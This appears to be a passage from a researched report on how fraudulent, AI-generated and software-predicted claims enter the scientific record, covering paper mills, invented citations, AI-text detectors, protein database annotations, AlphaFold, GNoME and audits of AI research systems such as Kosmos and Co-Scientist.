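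The choice of examples matters most for Chinese researchers, since the model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and might have learned to recognize a style of English. Scancar and colleagues find this less worrying because false alarms were rare and because 90% of the paper-mill papers the model missed had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all papers in the two tests. That comparison is misleading because half of the test papers were genuine, and few of those came from China. About 90% of the paper-mill papers must therefore have had Chinese first authors, so the model missed these about as often as it missed others. With so few genuine Chinese papers in the tests, false alarms on such papers could also easily have gone unnoticed.

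Three journals now use the model to screen submissions. Editors make the final decision and never reject a paper on the model's score alone. They also don't tell authors when the model flags their paper, so that paper mills can't adjust their templates.

### Editors, images and journals

Better paraphrasing can remove a template, but some evidence of fraud is outside the text. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied who handled fraudulent papers, using *PLOS ONE* because it names the editor of each article. For 276,956 articles and 18,329 editors, they calculated how many retractions to expect by chance for each editor, given how many papers the editor accepted and in which years.

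Twenty-two editors had significantly more retractions than expected. Richardson and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of flagged editors, or roughly one of the 22, would be flagged by chance. They ran similar tests on critical comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, and on whose papers went to the flagged editors. Altogether they flagged 45 editors, who handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

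Being flagged doesn't prove an editor's misconduct, since an honest editor in a field full of fraud would also accept many papers that are later retracted. Richardson and colleagues had enough data to check for this effect of field only in cell biology, where their result held.

They also linked 2,213 papers that shared images. Papers in the same cluster tended to appear in the same years and with the same publishers, as expected if a business produced them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34% of these papers, even though reused images mean the experiments did not happen as described.

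Richardson and colleagues combined several experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers. The number of such papers has doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. Some of that growth may come from people searching harder. Tortured phrases are among the signs used to build the collection, so it can miss the same papers that searches for those phrases miss.

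Paper mills also respond to filters. One company, the Academic Research and Development Association, sells guaranteed publication and lists the journals where it can arrange this. Scopus indexed 39 of the journals listed in 2020 and later dropped 13 of them, or a third, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it indexed. In May 2021, the company removed some of the dropped journals from its website and added new ones.

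### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, the easiest of their errors to check because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP, a research center at the University of Minnesota, describes the method in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Software looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the record with the reference as cited. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as invented if none of them had it.

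The audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, spread across 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025 and to one in 277 for papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two, but 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were invented. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

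The software's precision was 91%, so about nine in every 100 references it flagged as invented were not invented. Practical Neurology notes that the audit did not estimate how many invented references it missed, and that it skipped references without identifiers. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that invented references have increased than of how common they are, as long as the software's error rate is similar every year. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause. Paper mills and deliberate fraud also produce invented references.

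Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a much larger number of invented references, 146,932 in 2025. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections, the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the archive that Topaz and colleagues used, PubMed Central. Some real references have no match because they are misspelled or their sources are obscure, so Zhao and colleagues measured the unmatched share before language models came into wide use and counted only the increase since then as invented.

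They estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The audit covered only the open-access part of the archive, but it probably found fewer mainly because it skipped references without identifiers, which invented references are likely to lack. The larger estimate could be too high if authors have begun to cite more material that databases don't index, which would also raise the share of unmatched references. In both studies, the sharpest increase starts in mid-2024.

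Existing checks stopped few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past the server's moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review. arXiv now penalizes authors for unchecked AI output.

References could be checked automatically before publication, but current tools raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong titles, wrong authors and invented references.

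| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At its rate, RefChecker would flag about 25 references in a paper whose 50 references were all good. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and many errors arose because the software misread references in PDF files. A person still has to check every flag, and most may be harmless. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, used conservative manual checks and confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented.

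An invented reference shows that nobody checked it. The sentence it supports may still be true, and a person may have thought of it.

### AI-written abstracts on arXiv

Other detectors analyze writing style. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used two of them to examine arXiv's decision to stop accepting unreviewed survey and position papers in computer science. Alpha estimates only the AI-written share of a whole collection, based on how often certain adjectives occur. Pangram, a commercial product, classifies individual texts.

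Elazar and Antoniak measured false alarms on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI, so they corrected its later estimates for this bias. The test doesn't fully settle the error rate for newer papers, because people who read a lot of AI text may have started to write like it. Older papers can't show whether a detector would mistake these people's writing for AI text.

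In 2025 Pangram classified 43.3% of computer science review abstracts and 23.3% of other abstracts as AI-written. The corrected Alpha figures were 28.2% and 18.9%. Reviews had the higher rate by both methods, which supports arXiv's reasoning, but there are far fewer reviews than other papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that there were 4,783 AI-written reviews that year and 26,801 other AI-written papers, so a filter that removed every review would miss about 85% of the papers with AI-written abstracts.

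These figures are for titles and abstracts. Of 430 papers whose abstracts Pangram had flagged, it classified only 57.9% as AI-written when it analyzed the full text. In many of the others, the authors may have used AI only for the abstract. Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge that the detectors can't distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one it only helped edit.

### From the wording to the idea

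None of these methods detects where a hypothesis came from. If a biologist rewrites a chatbot's idea about a protein and adds real references, the paper contains no odd phrases, template or invented citations to find. The methods may also flag a paper whose author thought of the mechanism himself and asked a model to improve his English.

Topaz, who wrote the *Lancet* audit, told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted a fake citation, which got through several rounds of review before someone noticed it. A flag from a reference checker would have been correct, but an editor would have been wrong to infer from it that AI had supplied the research.

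Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be poor at finding AI-generated ideas. Suppose that 230 of 1,000 papers have AI-written abstracts, which is close to the arXiv figure for papers other than reviews. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 contain a mechanism proposed by an AI system, and that half of those 50 have abstracts written by humans. The detector would flag 230 papers, of which 25 (11%) contain an AI-proposed mechanism, and would miss the 25 that have such a mechanism but a human-written abstract. The 50 and the half are invented. Nobody knows the real numbers, because finding them would require the information that authors leave out.

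Editors can check a claim's status without knowing its origin. Suchak and colleagues showed that 15 of 28 reported links with depression were weaker than they looked, and that result holds whether or not AI suggested any of the links. They had to find the related papers, read them in full and extract the statistics by hand. Depression was only one of the 138 health conditions in their collection.

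## Scientific databases that store predictions beside measurements

Checking a claim's status is much easier if someone noted it when the claim entered the record. Some biological databases have done this for more than 20 years, because software was assigning functions to genes long before chatbots could answer questions about proteins.

### Evidence codes in the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for what genes and their proteins do. Each annotation links one gene to one term, such as "DNA repair", and includes a source and an evidence code. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six groups.

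| Group | Example of a code | What supports the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | IDA, Inferred from Direct Assay | An experiment in the cited paper |
| Evolutionary history | IBA, Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor | Experiments on related genes, plus a family tree |
| Computational analysis | ISS, Inferred from Sequence or structural Similarity | A resemblance to another gene, with some input from a curator |
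| Author statement | TAS, Traceable Author Statement | A statement by the authors of the cited paper |
| Curator statement | IC, Inferred by Curator | A curator's own judgment |
| Automatic | IEA, Inferred from Electronic Annotation | Software, with no human review of the individual result |

People usually check the methods behind IEA annotations. In the most widely used method, a curator links a term to a sequence pattern that a family of proteins shares, and software then gives the term to every protein that matches. UniProt, the main protein database, has similar rules that transfer terms from well-studied proteins to others. Those annotations also get the code IEA (Gene Ontology, 2015). Users generally can't trace an IEA annotation to a particular experiment.

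Filtering is easy because the evidence code has its own field. A biologist who wants only experimental evidence about protein X can keep the rows with experimental codes and drop the rest, a use that the Alliance of Genome Resources' *Evidence codes* describes. But according to EMBL-EBI, the European institute that helps run UniProt, electronic methods account for more than 99% of the annotations in its Gene Ontology database, so the filter would keep less than 1% of them. The share that remains is much higher for humans, mice and yeast, but for a newly sequenced bacterium the filter may leave nothing.

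Some curators use the codes to stop predictions from building on one another. Curators at one mouse gene database copy a term from the matching human or rat gene only if an experiment on that gene supports it, and they reject any term with the code IEA.

Evidence codes identify the kind of evidence but not its strength. A marginal assay gets the same code as a decisive one, and IEA covers the output of both good and bad software.

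### How wrong functions spread between databases

Much automatic annotation software takes a newly sequenced protein, finds the most similar protein whose function is already recorded, and gives the new entry the same function. This is risky for enzymes, because two enzymes can share an ancestor and most of their structure but catalyze different reactions.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues measured how often public databases label enzymes with the wrong function in *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009). They chose 37 enzyme families that experiments had characterized well, and found 7,255 database entries labeled with one of those families' functions. For each entry, they checked whether the sequence fitted the broad group of related enzymes, fitted the specific family, contained the amino acids that the reaction needs, and matched a statistical model of the family closely enough.

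Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review, had error rates close to 0% for most families. Average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the group of enzymes, in the other three databases: TrEMBL (the unreviewed part of UniProt), GenBank NR (a large sequence archive) and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways). For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the entries in at least one database were wrong.

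The checks seem to have been accurate. Later experiments revealed the functions of 27 of the proteins, and 26 matched the classification by Schnoes and colleagues. However, they deliberately chose groups in which similar enzymes have different functions, so the error rates they found are probably higher than for proteins in general. The comparison also makes Swiss-Prot look slightly more accurate than it is, because curators review the best-studied proteins first, and those are the easiest to get right.

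Most of the errors (85% in GenBank NR) were overpredictions, meaning the label was more specific than the evidence allowed. Software could place a protein in a broad group, but the entry listed one particular reaction. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labeling such a protein only as a member of the group. This would leave many more proteins without a precise function listed.

Copying then spreads a mistake to other entries. One bacterial protein was labeled "mandelate racemase", although its sequence fitted a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven other proteins with nearly identical sequences had the same wrong label. When Schnoes and colleagues arranged the entries by date, they saw that later errors often clustered around a single early one. In 1993 almost none of the new GenBank NR entries for these families were wrong, but by 2005 about 40% were.

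Copying can also remove a qualification, as it does with hedges in prose. A database of protein domains (parts of proteins) used the label "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a domain found in enzymes with many different functions. Other databases copied the label without the word "domain", so it seemed to describe an enzyme that catalyzes both reactions, though no enzyme in that group does.

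It's rarely possible to prove that software copied a label, but a repeated typo can be good evidence. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found 99 protein entries in which "Putative" was misspelled as "Putaitve". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, as expected if software had copied the typo between related entries. In *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) traced whole sentences through UniProt and found that entries reuse them heavily, often without any sign of where they originated.

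Errors were also hard to remove. Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong entries in GenBank NR and found that 96% still listed the same wrong function. Only three had been corrected. GenBank NR is an archive of what researchers submitted, so its staff can't simply rewrite an entry, and a correction there wouldn't reach copies of the entry. Retraction notices can also fail to reach indexes.

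More recent work suggests that wrong labels are still common in some enzyme classes. A 2021 study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 proteins from a single class in the laboratory. The results, combined with the sequences of the remaining proteins, suggest that at least 78% of the class may be mislabeled. Many of these labels had, or could have had, an accurate evidence tag, because a tag that marks a function as assigned by software is accurate even if the function is wrong.

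### Protein names written by a language model

By 2022, more than 50 million proteins in UniProt were named only "Uncharacterized protein", because the usual software had found no function to copy. Google Research built ProtNLM, a language model that generates a protein's name from its amino acid sequence. EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* reported that UniProt had added more than 40 million of these names.

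ProtNLM's names went into TrEMBL, so they were already marked as unreviewed. UniProt also tags each automatic name with its source, and users can list all the names from ProtNLM. For names from one of UniProt's older systems, readers can click the tag to see the rule that produced the name, and they can find the previous name in the entry's history, as UniProt explains in a reply to the Biostars forum thread *Where/how do proteins with "-like" in their names get their names?* ProtNLM's names have no comparable rule to look up because a neural network generates them.

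ProtNLM gives each name a score between 0 and 1, but UniProt left the score off the entry page. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), the Google researcher Andreea Gane explains that users can get the score, along with the model's ten best guesses, by running a separate Python notebook. A biologist who only wanted a protein's name would probably never see the score. Gane also warns that a prediction can look plausible and be wrong.

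ProtNLM could have learned old errors from its training data. According to Levy Karin and Steinegger (2025), in *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, the model was trained on about 232 million pairs of sequences and names from 154 million UniProt entries. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt, has fewer than 600,000 entries, so more than 99% of the examples came from the unreviewed part. Google's team removed names that looked unsuitable, but a wrong name that looks normal, such as "mandelate racemase", would get through.

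*Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* (2023) checked the names without knowing the right answers. Closely related proteins should have similar names, so the study grouped proteins by sequence and measured how much the names varied within each group. In most groups they varied little. But in groups where no protein had a known function, the names were about twice as diverse on average as in groups where every protein had one (19% against 10%). One group of 53 proteins, which all fold into the same shape, had names as unrelated as "integrase", which cuts and joins DNA, and "dynein light chain", part of a molecular motor.

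The study identified 290 such groups, containing more than 37,000 proteins. This test can miss errors, since a model that gives the same wrong name to a whole family would pass it. The test also showed that the model did worst on proteins unlike any in its training data, which were the ones users most needed help with.

UniProt tightened its rules in release 2023_01 and now shows a name only if several models together give it a high enough score and an automatic check finds other support for it. Many of the dubious names went back to "uncharacterized". Release 2024_01 had 28,972,944 names from ProtNLM, according to slides by Cathy Wu of UniProt, down from the original 40 million. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as better names from other systems.

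A name withdrawn from UniProt can remain in copies of its data. In October 2022, Andorf (2022) posted files of ProtNLM names for maize genes, with the old UniProt name in one column and the new one, labeled "ProtNLM", in the next. The labels still correctly show which names came from the model. But the files were last updated before UniProt tightened its rules, so they may still contain names that UniProt has dropped.

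UniProt has been more cautious with other AI predictions. It invited outside teams to predict where proteins bind metals, and Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *UniProt* that every submission contained too many false positives. UniProt is also exploring whether language models could draft summaries of papers for the papers' authors to review.

### Enzyme functions that contradict the evidence

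The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is one of the most studied organisms, yet about a quarter of its proteins have no precisely known function. In 2023 DeepECtransformer, an AI model for enzymes, predicted exact reactions for more than 450 of them. Its developers tested three of these proteins in the laboratory, and all three catalyzed the predicted reaction.

de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the predictions by hand against papers and databases.

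| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing entry | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 245 |

Overall, 37% of the predictions were correct and 54% were wrong. The first two rows make the model look better at finding anything new than it was. Without them, 290 predictions remain, of which three were right and 245 (84%) were wrong. Most of the functions already in UniProt were also in the version used to train the model.

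A biologist could easily have spotted many of the errors. The model predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of sensor enzyme, although none of them resembles one and experiments had already shown that eight do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think the model defaulted to labels that were frequent in its training data when it lacked better evidence. They also found that correct predictions depended on a few specific amino acids in the protein's sequence, while wrong ones didn't. A database could perhaps use this difference to flag predictions that may be wrong.

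One of the three laboratory successes shows how a "tested" label can mislead. A protein called YciO catalyzed the predicted reaction in a test tube, but at 0.14 nanomoles per liter per minute, about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC, the *E. coli* enzyme known to catalyze it. Experiments in living cells had already shown that YciO doesn't perform the same function as TsaC. Its weak activity may be left over from a common ancestor. A curator who had read only the new paper could reasonably have used the code for a direct assay, and a user who filtered for experimental evidence would have kept the annotation.

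DeepECtransformer is a small, specialized model from 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. But similar errors still occur. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), a fine-tuned language model wrote descriptions of proteins, and its main error was a fluent, consistent description of the wrong protein. One protein that it described as a calcium sensor is actually an enzyme that removes phosphate from another protein. Even when the model got the basic function right, it sometimes added details that the curated entry didn't contain, which is the overprediction that Schnoes and colleagues found in 2009. Vague descriptions were the least harmful errors.

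### Protein structures

The Protein Data Bank is the main archive of protein structures. Most come from experiments such as X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fit a model of the protein to a map of where its electrons are. The archive also used to accept theoretical models based on calculation alone. In October 2006 it stopped taking them and kept the old ones in a separate directory. A workshop of structural biologists had recommended that the main archive contain only structures based on experiments, and that theoretical models have a separate public archive.

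AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, made this separation harder to maintain because many of its predictions are good enough that biologists want them next to experimental structures. The predictions have their own database, which holds more than 241 million structures according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. But UniProt also displays them on its protein pages, and since 2022 the American website of the Protein Data Bank has shown about a million computed models alongside experimental structures. The website marks experimental structures with a flask icon and computed models with a computer icon, and its searches leave out the models unless the user switches them on.

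AlphaFold gives each amino acid, or residue, a confidence score called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how accurately the model has placed the residue relative to its neighbors. Structure viewers color each residue by its score, from dark blue above 90 to orange below 50, so a user can see when one loop is much less certain than the rest. A high score doesn't guarantee that two distant parts of the protein are correctly positioned relative to each other.

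*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with experimental data for 102 proteins. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, which reflect human judgment and sometimes contain errors. Terwilliger and colleagues instead calculated new electron density maps from the X-ray data, without using those structures. They started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias in the maps should have favored AlphaFold.

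The finished structures still fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each predicted residue was from its position in the finished structure, to test how well the confidence score indicated accuracy. Distances are in ångströms (Å), and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

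| AlphaFold's confidence in the residue | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| For comparison: two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors grow steadily as the confidence score falls, but the label "very high confidence" may overstate how reliable a prediction is. Suppose a drug must fit into a pocket lined by ten residues, all with scores above 90. If each residue had a 90% chance of being within 2 Å of its correct position, and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were would be only 35% (0.9¹⁰). Neighboring residues tend to be wrong together, so the real chance is higher, but a chemist would still want to check the prediction.

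The predicted side chains, which stick out from the protein's backbone and often do its chemical work, also had errors. Among residues with scores of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed noticeably from the finished structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the data. Predictions were wrong just as often for residues that the original papers had identified as important as for the others.

Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that speed up experiments without replacing them. AlphaFold doesn't account for drugs, metal ions or other molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape. The proteins in this test were easier than average for AlphaFold, since 86% of their residues had scores above 90, compared with 36% in human proteins as a whole. The error rates for each band may apply to other proteins, but a typical human protein has a far larger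 share of its residues in the lower bands.

### Predicted crystals and the word "new"

Materials science went through a similar dispute in a few months. In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million crystal structures that calculations suggested were stable, meaning they wouldn't lower their energy by breaking up into other known compounds. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, so nearly all of them were still predictions.

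In 2024, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list of proposed compounds and found scant evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. Some were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also argued that GNoME had proposed compounds rather than new materials, because a compound becomes a "material" only when it has some function. Google DeepMind stood by its paper.

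The dispute over GNoME was partly about claim status. The calculations supported calling the crystals "predicted to be stable", but "discovery of new materials" sounds as if somebody has made them and found a use for them. The Materials Project, a public database that added many of the GNoME structures, handles this better by marking whether anyone has observed each compound in an experiment.

That mark is only as reliable as the experiment behind it, as the A-Lab showed. This robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixed and heated powders to make compounds that calculations had predicted, and used AI to interpret the X-ray patterns of the products. In a paper published the same day as GNoME's, the A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

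Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray patterns in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was disorder. Each element has its own fixed positions in a predicted crystal, but two similar elements often share the same positions at random in a real one, and the X-ray patterns can look much the same. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They added that automated analysis of the patterns was not yet reliable.

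Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyze the patterns better than the software had, but said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defense of the laboratory, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a compound exists. A database that relied on the A-Lab's own analysis would have changed "predicted" to "observed" for dozens of compounds that probably nobody had made in the predicted form.

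### Separate archives, tags, scores and removal

These databases use four main designs to keep predictions from passing as measurements.

| Design | Example | What happens when someone copies the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate archive | Protein Data Bank after 2006 | The identifier usually shows which archive it came from | Users want everything in one place |
| Tag | Gene Ontology evidence codes | The tag is lost unless the copier keeps that field | It gives the kind of evidence but not how good it is |
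| Numerical confidence | AlphaFold's pLDDT | The score stays in the file but not in a sentence about the protein | Users have to know what the number means |
| Removal | ProtNLM names withdrawn in 2023 | Older copies keep the claim | Good guesses disappear with bad ones |

Identifiers persist especially well because people need them to find the entry again. An experimental structure in the Protein Data Bank traditionally has a four-character code such as 7WAA, while an entry in the AlphaFold database has an identifier that begins with "AF". Anyone who knows the convention can recognize a prediction from the reference alone, much as readers could recognize a paper in *Medical Hypotheses* as speculative from the journal's name.

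Software can misread a confidence score even when the score stays with the prediction. AlphaFold's files store pLDDT in the column that experimental files use for the B-factor, a measure of how much an atom's position varies. A high B-factor signals uncertainty, but a high pLDDT signals confidence, so software that read pLDDT as a B-factor would treat the best parts of a prediction as the worst. *AlphaFold two years on* describes how the two main crystallography packages now convert pLDDT into B-factors automatically when a user imports a prediction.

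Readers can't assume that a deleted entry contained an error, because databases also delete entries for other reasons. UniProt (2025) planned to cut the number of proteins in its main database by 43% to get rid of near-duplicate genomes. The Enzyme Function Initiative (2025), which builds tools on top of UniProt, expected the number of entries to fall from about 253 million to 141 million, and noted that the affected pages had a banner about their likely removal. The sequences stay in UniProt's archive.

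There is little direct evidence of how often users pay attention to any of these labels. The clearest signs of use come from cases where somebody has turned the label into a rule, so that biologists don't have to remember to check it. The mouse curators have a policy of refusing IEA terms, crystallography software converts the confidence score automatically, and the Protein Data Bank's website hides computed models by default.

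People have sometimes ignored the label when using it was optional, for understandable reasons. ProtNLM's developers could have trained only on reviewed entries, but they would have lost more than 99% of their data. A biologist studying an obscure bacterium faces the same choice when filtering for experimental evidence returns no results. Database maintainers could measure how common this is by counting in their download logs how many users filter by evidence code and how many omit the evidence column from the files they save.

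## AI research systems in use: how accurate their hypotheses are and how they were reported

A protein database keeps each prediction in its own field, where it can have its own tag, but AI research systems write whole reports, in which a measurement, a citation and a guess can appear in consecutive sentences.

### Kosmos and its linked sources

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers, executes 42,000 lines of code, and writes three or four reports. Every statement in the reports links to its source, either a paper or the code that produced it.

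Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts, who did not see the linked code or papers, marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
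|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Nineteen interpretations are too few for a precise estimate of their accuracy, which could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Hypotheses and mechanisms are interpretations, so this accuracy rate, the lowest of those measured, is the relevant one for AI-generated speculation. If a conclusion depends on two data analyses, one fact from the literature and one interpretation, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 35% of the time.

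One of the system's findings shows that a claim can be traceable and still doubtful. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos genetic data on scarring of the heart muscle. The system used inherited differences in protein levels as a kind of natural experiment, and concluded that people with more of the enzyme SOD2 in their blood may develop less scarring. A separate human analysis of the same data agreed closely, with 31 of the 32 proteins that passed the significance threshold appearing in both.

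Kosmos then proposed a mechanism in which a variant in the SOD2 gene disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule, miR-222, binds and regulates the enzyme. Databases of predicted binding sites list no miR-222 site at that position. Earlier research had found that miR-222 binds somewhere in that region of the gene's RNA but had not established exactly where. A reader could follow links to a real variant and to real research on miR-222 without finding evidence that the variant affects miR-222 binding.

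In a similar case, Kosmos analyzed data on chilled mouse brains and concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA and not making new ones. The dataset contained only the amount of each substance at one moment, which can't show how fast a cell is making it. The conclusion would go beyond the data even if the code had no errors.

Readers can follow a link to see where the premises came from. To judge the inference, they also need to know which other explanations would fit the same premises, and a list of sources doesn't include those. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also say that no automated method can reliably determine whether one of its claims is accurate, new and important.

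The paper itself clearly marks where its results came from, with Kosmos's results in blue sections of the figures and the human checks in orange ones. It is less clear about which claims are still speculative. One heading calls SOD2 "a driver of myocardial fibrosis", which drops the "may" and suggests the wrong direction, since the analysis found that the enzyme probably protects against scarring. Laboratory tests of the mechanism were still under way.

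### Comparing Kosmos with random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently audited Kosmos on three questions about how cells and tumors respond to radiation in *When AI Does Science*. They reconstructed each claim from the public data, then repeated the analysis with thousands of randomly chosen genes. If random genes predict the outcome just as well, the biological explanation for the chosen genes adds nothing.

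| Kosmos's claim | Result for the chosen genes | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells activate p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation turns down one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation turns up another group of genes | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
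| Twelve genes predict relapse after treatment for prostate cancer | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients (0.5 is guessing) | 1.7% by concordance, 37% by size of effect |

Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result (the 12 genes) and one false result (the DNA-repair genes). OGT also failed, but their count excludes it because it shared a hypothesis with CDO1.

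"Unsupported" would be a better label than "false" for the first claim. With four cell lines, even a perfect ranking in either direction arises by chance one time in 12, so the data could hardly have confirmed the claim even if it were true.

The result for CDO1 is less secure than it looks. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by scanning thousands of genes in this dataset for a high correlation, it was bound to find a gene that did this well, and a test on the same dataset can't distinguish a real effect from chance. Nusrat and Nusrat concede that new data would have been better. With some effort, a reader could find out from Kosmos's linked code how many genes it tried.

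Keenan's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* describes a pilot at the University of Melbourne in which three teams tried an AI research system, which the article doesn't name. All three found spurious citations, overconfident conclusions and unsupported hypotheses. One team gave the system data on proteins in amniotic fluid. The system's main finding was a mechanism by which fetal cells sort proteins differently as pregnancy advances, but the evidence came from a small number of samples. The researchers thought it more likely that different tissues were shedding material into the fluid at different stages. They did get a new research direction and a list of candidate markers they had not prioritized.

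### Google's Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's Co-Scientist uses several Gemini-based agents to propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known hypothesis is about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel in a protein shell, or capsid, like that of a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). But they have no genes for a tail, which a phage needs to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs are found in many species.

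José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had already worked out why. The capsids leave the cell without tails and pick up loose ones from different phages, and the tail determines which species they can enter. The researchers kept this secret while they applied for a patent. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Co-Scientist received only their research question, introduction and list of references. Within two days it proposed that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the team's paper on the test, reports in its abstract that this was Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis.

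People then disagreed about how much of the answer was already in print. An earlier paper from Penadés's group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), had reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only the tails from phages. The new part of the answer was that they can use tails from phages other than the one that activated them. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the team's own hypothesis, which followed from its earlier finding that cf-PICIs occur in many species.

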